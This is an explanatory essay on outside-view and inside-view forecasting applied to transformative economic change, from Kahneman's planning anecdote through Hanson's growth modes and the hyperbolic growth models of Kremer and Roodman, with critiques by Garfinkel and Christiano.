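# The Outside View and the Inside View in Forecasting Transformative Change

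## What the outside view and the inside view are

The outside view and the inside view are two approaches to forecasting. Someone who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar past cases and leaves aside the details of the present one. Someone who takes the inside view predicts from those details, using a plan, a scenario or a theory of the causes involved. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the distinction in the 1970s while studying errors of judgment, and it has since spread to project management, economics and technology forecasting.

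Kahneman came to the distinction while working on a textbook. In 1976 he was part of a team in Israel developing a high-school course in judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from a later book, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a team member and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team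 carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) gave the same figures in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. The forecasts were 18 to 30 months, 40 percent of teams gave up, the others took seven to ten years, and the project actually took about eight. A LessWrong forum post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reproduces the passage. Later versions differ in small ways that don't affect the point. In planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's (2006) retelling in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, another member of the team puts the question to the expert, and schools use the curriculum "rarely" rather than never. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave the shortest completion time as "seven, eight years".

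Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and did not count it as evidence for the outside view. Fox relied on his memory of an unstated number of teams. The story better illustrates how one person can hold two forecasts at once. Fox had written down about two years, like everyone else, and had not connected what he knew about other teams with his own team's prospects until Kahneman asked.

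### The definitions of 1979 and 1993

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two types of information in *Intuitive Prediction*. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases have turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky called it the "internal approach" when a forecaster concentrates on the components of the problem, and the "external approach" when the forecaster treats the problem as one of many. A forecaster taking the external approach to a project would ask "how long do such projects usually last?"

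Kahneman and Tversky blamed the internal approach for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Part of their explanation is arithmetical. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5 percent each, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A planner who dismisses each mishap as improbable will miss this. A planner using the external approach doesn't have to guess which mishap will occur, because the completion times of past projects already include the delays that mishaps caused.

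Kahneman and Tversky did not tell forecasters to throw the details away. Their procedure has the expert choose a reference class (the set of past cases similar enough for their frequencies to apply), estimate its distribution of outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and then pull the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

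Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The forecast is the class average when ρ = 0, because the expert's impressions then have no predictive value, and it equals the expert's intuitive estimate when ρ = 1. In their example, a publishing expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The expert believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and a forecast of 8,800 copies.

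The same rule can be applied to the curriculum team. If its own estimate is two years and the average for the teams that finished is eight and a half, the middle of Fox's range, then even a generous ρ of 0.6 gives a forecast of 4.6 years, more than double what the team expected. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically, and they offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

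Kahneman and Lovallo drew the contrast more sharply in 1993. In their definition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* quotes, the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and involves no detailed forecast of how the project will unfold. It relies on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". With the inside view, forecasters anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman and Lovallo also claimed that when people apply both methods with equal intelligence and skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate.

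The 1970s formula includes an adjustable weight, ρ, and a forecaster with a good record may set it to rely heavily on the details of the case. The 1993 definition instead describes two separate modes of thought and recommends one of them. Much of the later disagreement about transformative change is in effect about how to set that weight when no one has a record to base it on.

### A frequency, a trend and a causal model

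Neither definition makes clear whether extrapolating a trend, the most common tool of long-run forecasting, belongs to the inside or the outside view. Kahneman treated it as part of the inside view. His team had projected forward the pace of its first two chapters, and he counted this as part of the mistake because those chapters were the easy ones and the team was most committed when it wrote them. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also listed "extrapolating trends" among the habits of the inside view, in a 2002 review that Hanson (2005) quotes in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Many later writers count trends as outside view, as part of a general widening of the term that also took in intuitive priors and deference to experts.

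*EA Concepts Inside View Outside View* explains the two views using a journey to work, and the same example can illustrate all three. Suppose a commuter leaves home at 8:15 and must be at her desk by nine. A year ago the trip took 30 minutes. It has lengthened by about a minute a month and now takes 42. She wants to know whether leaving at 8:15 will still get her there on time in six months.

She might count how often she was late on the last 200 mornings when she left at 8:15. If she was late on ten of them, she would put her chance of being late at 5 percent. This estimate is a frequency in a reference class. It assumes that the future morning will resemble the past ones, and it doesn't depend on the order in which they occurred.

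She might instead use trend extrapolation, which means extending the line. If the trip keeps getting longer by a minute a month, in six months it will take 48 minutes, and she will be late on a typical day. This method uses the order of the mornings, which the count ignored. It assumes that whatever has been lengthening the trip will keep doing so at the same pace, but she doesn't need to know what that is. A regularity that someone projects without any account of its cause is called a model-free trend.

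Or she might ask why the trip has grown longer. If the reason is roadworks that have gradually spread along her route, and the council will finish them in three months, in six months the trip should be back to 30 minutes. This is a causal model. It describes what produces the quantity, so she can use it to work out what happens when the causes change.

She has drawn three different answers from the same year of mornings. Only the causal model could have predicted a turn in the trend, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If the real reason is a new housing estate that is still filling up, the model-free trend will be more accurate than her theory about the roadworks. Calling both the count and the line "the outside view" hides that they give different answers and would fail for different reasons.

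### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Extending a trend requires choosing a curve. The commuter used a straight line. For quantities that contribute to their own growth, such as populations and economies, forecasters usually choose between exponential and hyperbolic curves. Over long periods, that choice affects the forecast more than almost anything else.

Let N be the size of the quantity and t the time. Growth is exponential when the increase per year is a fixed proportion of the current size:

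dN/dt = aN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(at)

N₀ is the size at the start and a is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / a, which is the same at every size N. At 3 percent growth a year, it is about 23 years.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with size:

dN/dt = aN^(1+b), with b above 0

Dividing both sides by N shows the difference. The proportional growth rate is now aN^b, which climbs as N climbs. The solution is

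N(t) = (N₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The expression in the first bracket starts positive and shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at t = 1/(abN₀^b), when N becomes infinite. If b = 0, the equation reduces to the exponential one, and N stays finite at any finite t.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, so with b = 1 each takes half as long. The table compares two quantities that start at size 1 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

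| Growth in size | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic (b = 1): years for this doubling | Hyperbolic (b = 1): years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 199.8 |

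The hyperbolic doublings take 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … years. This sum never exceeds 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. A weaker feedback only delays the date when the curve reaches infinity. With b = 0.5 and the same first century, that date comes after about 341 years. No real population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing its subject before then. The equation doesn't show when this will happen or what will happen instead.

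The two curves are also hard to tell apart early on. In year 50, the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, a gap of about 6 percent that errors in historical data could easily obscure. By year 199, the exponential quantity is about 4 and the hyperbolic one is about 200.

### Why transformative change is the hard case

Transformative change here means change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the spread of farming. It makes every method described so far harder to apply, beginning with the choice of a reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises choosing a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable to the project. A rail planner can do both, because the world has built many railways. Someone forecasting a transformation of the whole economy has at most a handful of comparable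 events, and can enlarge the class only by including less similar ones. Flyvbjerg, a strong advocate of reference class forecasting, grants that suitable classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

Kahneman and Tversky described some forecasting problems as essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They held that experts must base these forecasts on singular information alone, meaning evidence about the particular case. They also addressed the objection that forecasts adjusted toward an average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. This answer is enough for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less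 reassuring when the exceptional outcome is the event being forecast and will happen once or not at all.

Kahneman and Tversky observed that long-term forecasters never have directly relevant distributions, because the relevant outcomes lie in the distant future. They proposed a hybrid method instead. To predict England's share of the world market for a new type of urban transport in 2000, they would have taken England's current shares across many technologies and adjusted them for the long-term trend in its trading position. They also noted that weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, and credited this to repetition and prompt feedback. Someone forecasting the next century has neither to learn from.

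The causes themselves may also change. Kahneman and Tversky noted that experts tend to assume normal conditions and to declare that "all bets are off" if conditions change drastically. A transformation is such a change, so frequencies and trends from before it may no longer apply, for the same reason that the commuter's line fails when the roadworks end. A causal model is hard to trust too, because nobody has seen the new causes operate and there is little to check the model against.

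People have drawn opposite lessons from this. In 2005 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether we overestimate technical change because we imagine the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *Taboo "Outside View"* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs of artificial general intelligence to learn from. He thought it exactly backwards to claim that, since no one has ever seen such a takeoff, only outside-view considerations can help in understanding it.

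When should a forecaster of transformative change trust past cases or a long trend over a theory of the causes? What would the theory have to get right before the forecaster should trust it instead?

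## The case for treating past growth eras as a reference class

Robin Hanson treats past transformations as a reference class. By his count there have been three or four, and after each one growth settled at a pace many times faster than before. He uses these jumps to estimate when another might come and how fast the economy would grow after it. He set out the argument formally in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000). In 2008 he retold it for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and for blog readers in *Outside View of Singularity*.

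Hanson divides history into growth modes, very long periods in which total growth keeps a roughly steady doubling time. Each mode gives way, with little warning, to a faster one. The blog post lists four of these transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand and industry about two hundred. The list does not include fire, writing or computers. In Hanson's view, nearly all innovations, including famous ones, happen within an era and leave its growth rate about the same.

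The doubling times below come from the May 2000 revision of the paper. Dividing each era's doubling time by the next era's gives the speed-up between them. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by a past speed-up gives a forecast of the next era's doubling time.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Next doubling time, if the coming jump is as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
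| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 | 37 days |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 | 20 days |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 | 96 days |

So the next economy would double every three weeks to three months. At three months it would grow sixteenfold in a year, and at three weeks more than 100,000-fold. Even the AI industry's forecasts are far lower. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several, ranging from 10 to 15 percent a year, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thinks possible, to a doubling every year. The two economists consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and Hanson's forecast covers a century.

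### The data and the fitted curve

According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output over such a span; earlier work had used population. The two measures differ little for most of the span. Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, assuming that income per head stayed roughly constant for a long time. Hanson used De Long's series and expressed output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

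For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer estimates. One put the population at about 10,000 around two million years ago, and the other put it at about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to the roughly four million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, so over two million years the population doubled about every 230,000 years during the hunting era. The figure for brains comes from fossil data, in which the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the size of the largest brain doubled every 34 million years.

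To the 54 data points on world product, Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + A₃·2^(t/D₃) + A₄·2^(t/D₄)

Each term is an economy growing with its own fixed doubling time D. A slow term with a large starting size A makes up nearly all of the total at first. A fast term starts out negligible, overtakes the slow one, and from then on mostly determines how fast the total grows. In Hanson's fit, the farming term became the largest in 4700 BC and the industrial term in 1903. He chose the A's and D's that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10 percent miss counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950.

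The four-term model has eight parameters, two per term. Hanson reports that its average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which has at most three parameters and reaches infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from the extra parameters, which would improve the fit on any data. The remaining errors also come in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so the model misses neighboring points in the same direction, and the 54 points carry less information than 54 independent points would.

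The table of eras has only three doubling times for world product, and the fit has four. The missing one, 58 years, falls between farming and industry and matches no recognizable era. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from one mode to the next. He therefore tried a second model, which joins modes x and y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

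C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson preferred this model, which again has eight parameters, for three modes and two values of a, and reduces the total squared error by 8.5 percent. The estimate of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which fits with farmers and hunters having competed for the same land. For the switch to industry it is 0.094, so gradual that the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020. The industrial mode's eventual doubling time is 6.3 years rather than 15.

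Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy is large, dense or advanced enough. The new mode may then grow for a long time inside the old economy without noticeably affecting the total. He suggests scientific journals as possible evidence of this. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. If this explanation is right, a forecaster should look for an activity already growing at the next era's speed. Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years.

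### Why Hanson's published forecasts differ

Hanson has given several versions of the forecast. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a jump within about 50 years. In March 2000, under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he described the revised paper as basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. He was more guarded in the abstract of the December 2000 version, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

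| Text | Next doubling time | Date of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Message, June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| Paper, May 2000, sum of exponentials | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| Paper, May 2000, CES | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| Paper, December 2000 | Days, not years | Within the next century |
| Blog post, 2008 | A week to a month | "Perhaps overdue" |
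| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | A week to a month | Overdue, or around 2075 |

Most of the spread in projected doubling times comes from whether the 58-year term counts as an era. If it does, the 57-fold jump from farming to industry splits into a 15-fold jump and a fourfold one, and repeating those gives doubling times of one year and four years, respectively. The CES model has no such term and starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15, so all its estimates are one to two weeks. The IEEE Spectrum article appears to mix the two starting points. It gives speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and a current doubling time of 15 years, which together imply three weeks to three months, but its published range of a week to a month fits a starting point of about six years.

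Hanson dates the jump by counting doublings of output instead of years. World product doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven or eight times in the farming era. If the industrial era lasts for a similar number of doublings, we can estimate when it should end. It had produced about ten by 2008, which is why he called the next transition perhaps overdue. If it instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain era did, the transition comes in about 2075. The dates also depend on how the doublings are counted. When Hanson counted only the growth of each era's own term while that term was the largest, the CES dates shifted from 1976, 1996 and 2072 to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

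In the same year as the first growth-mode paper, Hanson (1998) took a different approach in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, basing his forecast on a causal model of the supply and demand for investment. In that model, human impatience holds growth down until the share of capital that people save comes close to the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps, after which growth can become very fast. He inferred that the share saved had risen from 13 percent of the share kept in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, and extending that rise to nearly 100 percent gave a date near 2150. He doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward, because it would have to raise the return on almost every kind of investment at once. The date was about a century later than the one he had reached from the record of past growth jumps in his June 1998 message.

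Hanson also used the reference class to forecast who would benefit. In the 2008 blog post, he argued that each new mode had favored its early adopters less than the one before. He reasoned that species that can't share information advance by displacing each other, whereas trading societies can copy each other. He noted that the Industrial Revolution gave Britain little gain relative to the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that the next jump should bring only moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

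### Erdil's phase-transition model

Hanson's sample dates are not probabilities. The researcher Ege Erdil later supplied some, using only the lengths of the two completed human eras, 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming. Erdil assumed that every further doubling in an era carries the same chance of being the last. Nobody knows that chance, so he started from a standard uninformative prior and updated it on the two completed eras, and on the fact that the industrial era has survived ten doublings so far. The result reduces to a short formula:

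P(the era lasts at least d more doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

The total of 26.4 doublings is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10 for the three eras. At the recent pace of about 20 years per doubling, the chance of a jump is 14 percent within 40 years and 29 percent within a century. It reaches 50 percent after 11 doublings, or about 220 years. A cruder calculation assumes a 10 percent chance per doubling, because the current era has lasted ten doublings, and gives a median of seven doublings.

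Hanson thinks the industrial era is due to end because it has already lasted more doublings than hunting or farming did. In Erdil's model, its survival is evidence that eras can be long, which lowers the estimated chance of a jump from about 12 percent per doubling to under 8. Which view is right depends on whether eras have a typical length, and two completed eras are too few to tell. Erdil also tried a distribution that allows for extremely long eras, which lowers the chance of a jump within two doublings to about 5 percent. He thought this less realistic because it gives weight to eras of thousands of doublings, which physical limits probably rule out.

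Erdil meant forecasters to start from these numbers and adjust them for other evidence. To believe that a jump will probably come within two doublings, a forecaster needs evidence that is six times as likely if the jump is that near as if it isn't. At the time, Erdil thought progress in AI was much weaker evidence than that, although he gave AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause if a jump came within the next hundred years or so. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which is one and a half doublings.

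Erdil also concluded that the past jumps came with less than half a doubling time of warning, which today would be under ten years. If he is right, the ordinary growth figures of recent decades are almost no evidence for or against a jump this century.

### How much three or four cases can support

Hanson ran one test using only data up to 1900. His sum of exponentials predicts that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicts only 22-fold growth because it puts the industrial takeover at 2060 instead of 2020, though it gets nearly the same final doubling time. Hanson concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates. But by 1900 the industrial speed-up had been under way for more than a century, so the test shows that the model can continue a jump already visible in the data, not that it can anticipate a new one, as the forecast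 requires.

A harder test is to forecast from 1700, when growth had sped up only twice, by factors of 148 and 267. Dividing the farming era's doubling time of 860 years by these factors predicts a next doubling time of three to six years, but the industrial economy has taken 15 years or more to double. A forecaster who assumed that farming would last 8.7 doublings, as hunting did in the same fit, would have expected the jump around the year 2780. Assuming 16 doublings, as in the brain era, would have put it after the year 9000. The forecaster would have been right that a very large jump was possible, but would have overestimated its speed by a factor of three to five and dated it at least a thousand years too late.

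Growth since 2000 counts against the model Hanson preferred. When two modes are equal in size, the CES formula makes total growth the average of their two rates. For 2020 this comes to a doubling about every 12 or 13 years, or growth of nearly 6 percent a year. The world economy has instead been doubling about every 20 years. Growth has not sped up toward the 6.3-year doubling time that the forecasts of one to two weeks start from.

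The early data are weaker still. If the hunting era began around 200,000 BC instead of two million BC, as some estimates suggest, its doubling time would be nearer 23,000 years. The jump from brains to hunting would then be about 1,500-fold and the jump from hunting to farming 27-fold, widening the forecast to between four days and seven months. Slow population growth in that era may also reflect people spreading into empty continents without becoming any more productive on a given piece of land. Hanson grants that brain growth isn't directly comparable with growth in world product. Leaving brains out doesn't change the original range of three weeks to three months, since the jumps to farming and industry set both ends of it, but it leaves only two cases.

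Critics doubt that the cases belong together. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a reply to Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed setting aside the shared label and looking at the events themselves. Then, he wrote, the "force of implication from agriculture to self-improving AI tends to sound pretty weak". One commenter on the reply called the argument numerology, saying that the past changes were so loosely related and that no physical reason requires the pattern to continue. Yudkowsky also objected to the tone of the 2008 post in which Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Hanson answered that he had engaged with the arguments about AI at length and that the projection had never been his whole case.

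Hanson's case would be stronger if the growth jumps had a common cause, and he has suggested one. In the paper he speculates that what was new about industry was that knowledge spread through networks of specialists, whereas earlier it had spread with seeds and tools. According to a comment on the forum post *The Outside View Isn't Magic*, his later book *The Age of Em* offers a broader version, in which changes in how innovations spread may have caused the last three jumps. If so, the jumps are cases of one process and form a real reference class. But the argument then relies on a causal model, which needs its own evidence.

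Hanson's main defense is that the alternatives are worse. In IEEE Spectrum he says that we would be fools to confidently expect all patterns to continue, but that it is "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". A detailed scenario of how machine intelligence will arrive has many steps, and people forget how quickly errors accumulate. Assuming that growth will stay at about 3 percent is also an extrapolation, from a single era, and someone who extrapolated the same way in the farming era would eventually have been wrong by a factor of 57. This defense works well against anyone who rules out another jump. It gives less support to the figure of three weeks to three months, because even the best available method can be too weak to justify a number.

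The defense also leaves open which pattern to extend. On the 2025 podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu, Hanson is described as liking to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is so small that the trend implies centuries until full automation, a conclusion the two guests reject. Growth may not even have come in separate jumps. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky regards it as undisputed that the modern phase is far shorter and faster than those before it, but says this could reflect either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. If growth accelerated continuously, the whole record is a single case.

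## The case for extrapolating the long curve of world output

Hanson's growth modes divide economic history into eras. A rival approach fits one curve to the whole record, with growth speeding up as the world economy gets larger. If the curve is right, the farming and industrial revolutions were parts of one long acceleration, and a forecaster can expect more acceleration without counting past jumps between eras.

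### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for such a curve comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows until the available technology can feed no more people. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can then use the invention, because one farmer's use of a better plow design doesn't stop others from using it.

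Output Y depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land, which counts as 1:

Y = A·N^α, with α below 1

Extra people working the same land add less and less output, so income per head, A·N^(α−1), falls as population rises. In the simplest version, population adjusts at once until income per head equals a subsistence level ȳ:

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Technology improves in proportion to the number of potential inventors, where g is the research productivity of each:

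(dA/dt)/A = gN

By the second equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Therefore

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1, so doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate. The result is similar, though the feedback is weaker, if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If α is two-thirds, the growth rate then rises with the two-thirds power of population.

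Kremer compared this model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The fit worsens at the end of the series. The line implies that the 1980 population of 4.45 billion would grow by 2.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.8 percent. Kremer's fuller model allows for this because incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can respond, and people with high incomes have fewer children. The theory therefore includes an end to accelerating population growth, unlike the 1960 forecast of an infinite population in November 2026.

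The second test uses geography. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology ranked in order of their size, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out long before. The chance of five regions falling in that order at random is 1 in 120.

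This test relies much less on guesses about ancient population, but it has only five cases, and they differed in more than size. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suited to farming than Australia. The magnitudes also fit less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his regressions. Even then, the model gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometer, compared with the estimate of 0.36 that he used.

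### Roodman's random curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied not population but gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He did the work at a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. His main series, in 1990 dollars, starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

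He wanted a model with room for accidents such as plagues and wars. An ordinary fitted curve treats the Black Death as a temporary miss, after which output should return to the line. In his model, a shock changes everything that follows, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. Informally, at each instant

growth rate of GWP = a·GWP^b + δ + a random shock

where δ is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on size. Given output at one date, the model yields a probability distribution for output at any later date. Roodman chose the parameters that made the actual sequence of GWP figures most probable. His estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

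Roodman's post for Coefficient Giving reports simulations from the fitted model. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE and others have not reached it by 5000 CE. Actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. When the simulations start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it made almost no difference.

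The 16 years measure how precisely the data locate the median if the equation is right. Roodman tested the equation itself at 14 dates. For each date, he refitted it using only earlier data, simulated output forward to that date, and calculated the percentile of actual output among the simulated values. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the earlier surges. The probability of this happening by chance at any three given dates is one in a thousand. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in recent decades.

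Accounting for recent slow growth delays the projected date of infinite output by about two decades. On a hyperbolic curve, the number of years left before output becomes infinite is 1/(b × the current growth rate). If 28 years were left in 2019, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year. It had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7 percent a year. With that rate, the same formula gives a date of about 2069, outside the published range. The curve reaches infinity in 2047 only because its growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy, not from how fast the economy is growing.

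### What to make of an infinity

In his post for Coefficient Giving, Roodman treats the infinite output as a sign that the model loses accuracy outside a certain range, as classical physics does near the speed of light, rather than as a forecast. Some time before 2047, a factor that the equation leaves out must start to matter. One such factor may be the time inventions take to spread. The equation treats innovation as continuous and instantly worldwide, but with any delay the totals become enormous and stay finite.

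When Roodman added a depletable stock of natural resources to his model, output took off a thousand years earlier and then collapsed because growth had used up the resources it depended on. He concluded that the long record indicates instability more than any particular outcome. Output could shoot up, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or it could crash.

He also disputes the usual view that accelerating growth, rather than steady growth, needs explaining. In the growth model that Robert Solow made standard in the 1950s, some output is invested in new machinery, but the economist sets the growth rates of technology and the workforce. The model produces steady growth because the economist assumed it. Roodman drops that assumption in an example where an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation,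 investment doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If the next generation adds four times as much to each input, every input goes from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Roodman has a causal model behind the curve, though he presents the result as an outside view. He uses "inside view" for the expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will finish catching up. But he has warned against taking the distinction too seriously, since the hyperbolic curve and Hanson's sum of exponentials are both arguably outside views.

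### The attack on the data

The data for years before about 1500 rest on thin evidence. Kremer took most of his population series from an atlas compiled by McEvedy and Jones, who wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

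Kremer argued that such errors should bias the data against his theory. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what his theory predicts. This argument holds for random errors, but not when a whole stretch of the series comes from one guess.

The result depends heavily on the earliest entries in his table. Population grows by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073 percent from then until 1600, so the rate appears to double. If the first period starts in 5000 BC instead, its rate is 0.071 percent, almost the same as the second. The whole acceleration before 1600 therefore depends on the estimate that the population rose only from four million to five million in the first five thousand years.

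Garfinkel found much the same with a regression on the figures up to 1700. His estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, and a b of zero means ordinary exponential growth. Roodman objected that the paper focused on rejecting Kremer's value, b = 1, when any b above zero implies that output reaches infinity in finite time. Garfinkel accepted the point. But his range includes zero and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to distinguish no acceleration from strong acceleration using the pre-industrial figures.

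Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological estimates, which infer population from radiocarbon dates. They often show a burst of growth in one region within a particular millennium, usually around the time the researchers think intensive farming began. He considered his best-grounded datasets weak evidence against continuous acceleration, but thought there was a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence was useless for the question.

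He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as a hyperbola. Most prominent economic historians describe it that way. Farming economies got their energy from plants, animals, wind and water, and grew largely by clearing land and adopting new crops, whereas industrial economies burn fossil fuels and do organized research. The Industrial Revolution also began in Britain rather than China, which had about thirty times as many people and comparable technology. The point about Britain is weaker than it looks, because Kremer applied his theory to populations that share ideas, and the theory doesn't imply that the largest country within such a group will lead.

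### Christiano's reply

In comments on the paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since getting the population of AD 1 wrong by a factor of 1.5 would make the comparison of growth rates unreliable. But he denied that this favors a one-off transition. He argued that when the data are bad, forecasters should rely on whichever view seemed more plausible beforehand, which for him was continuous acceleration with random shocks.

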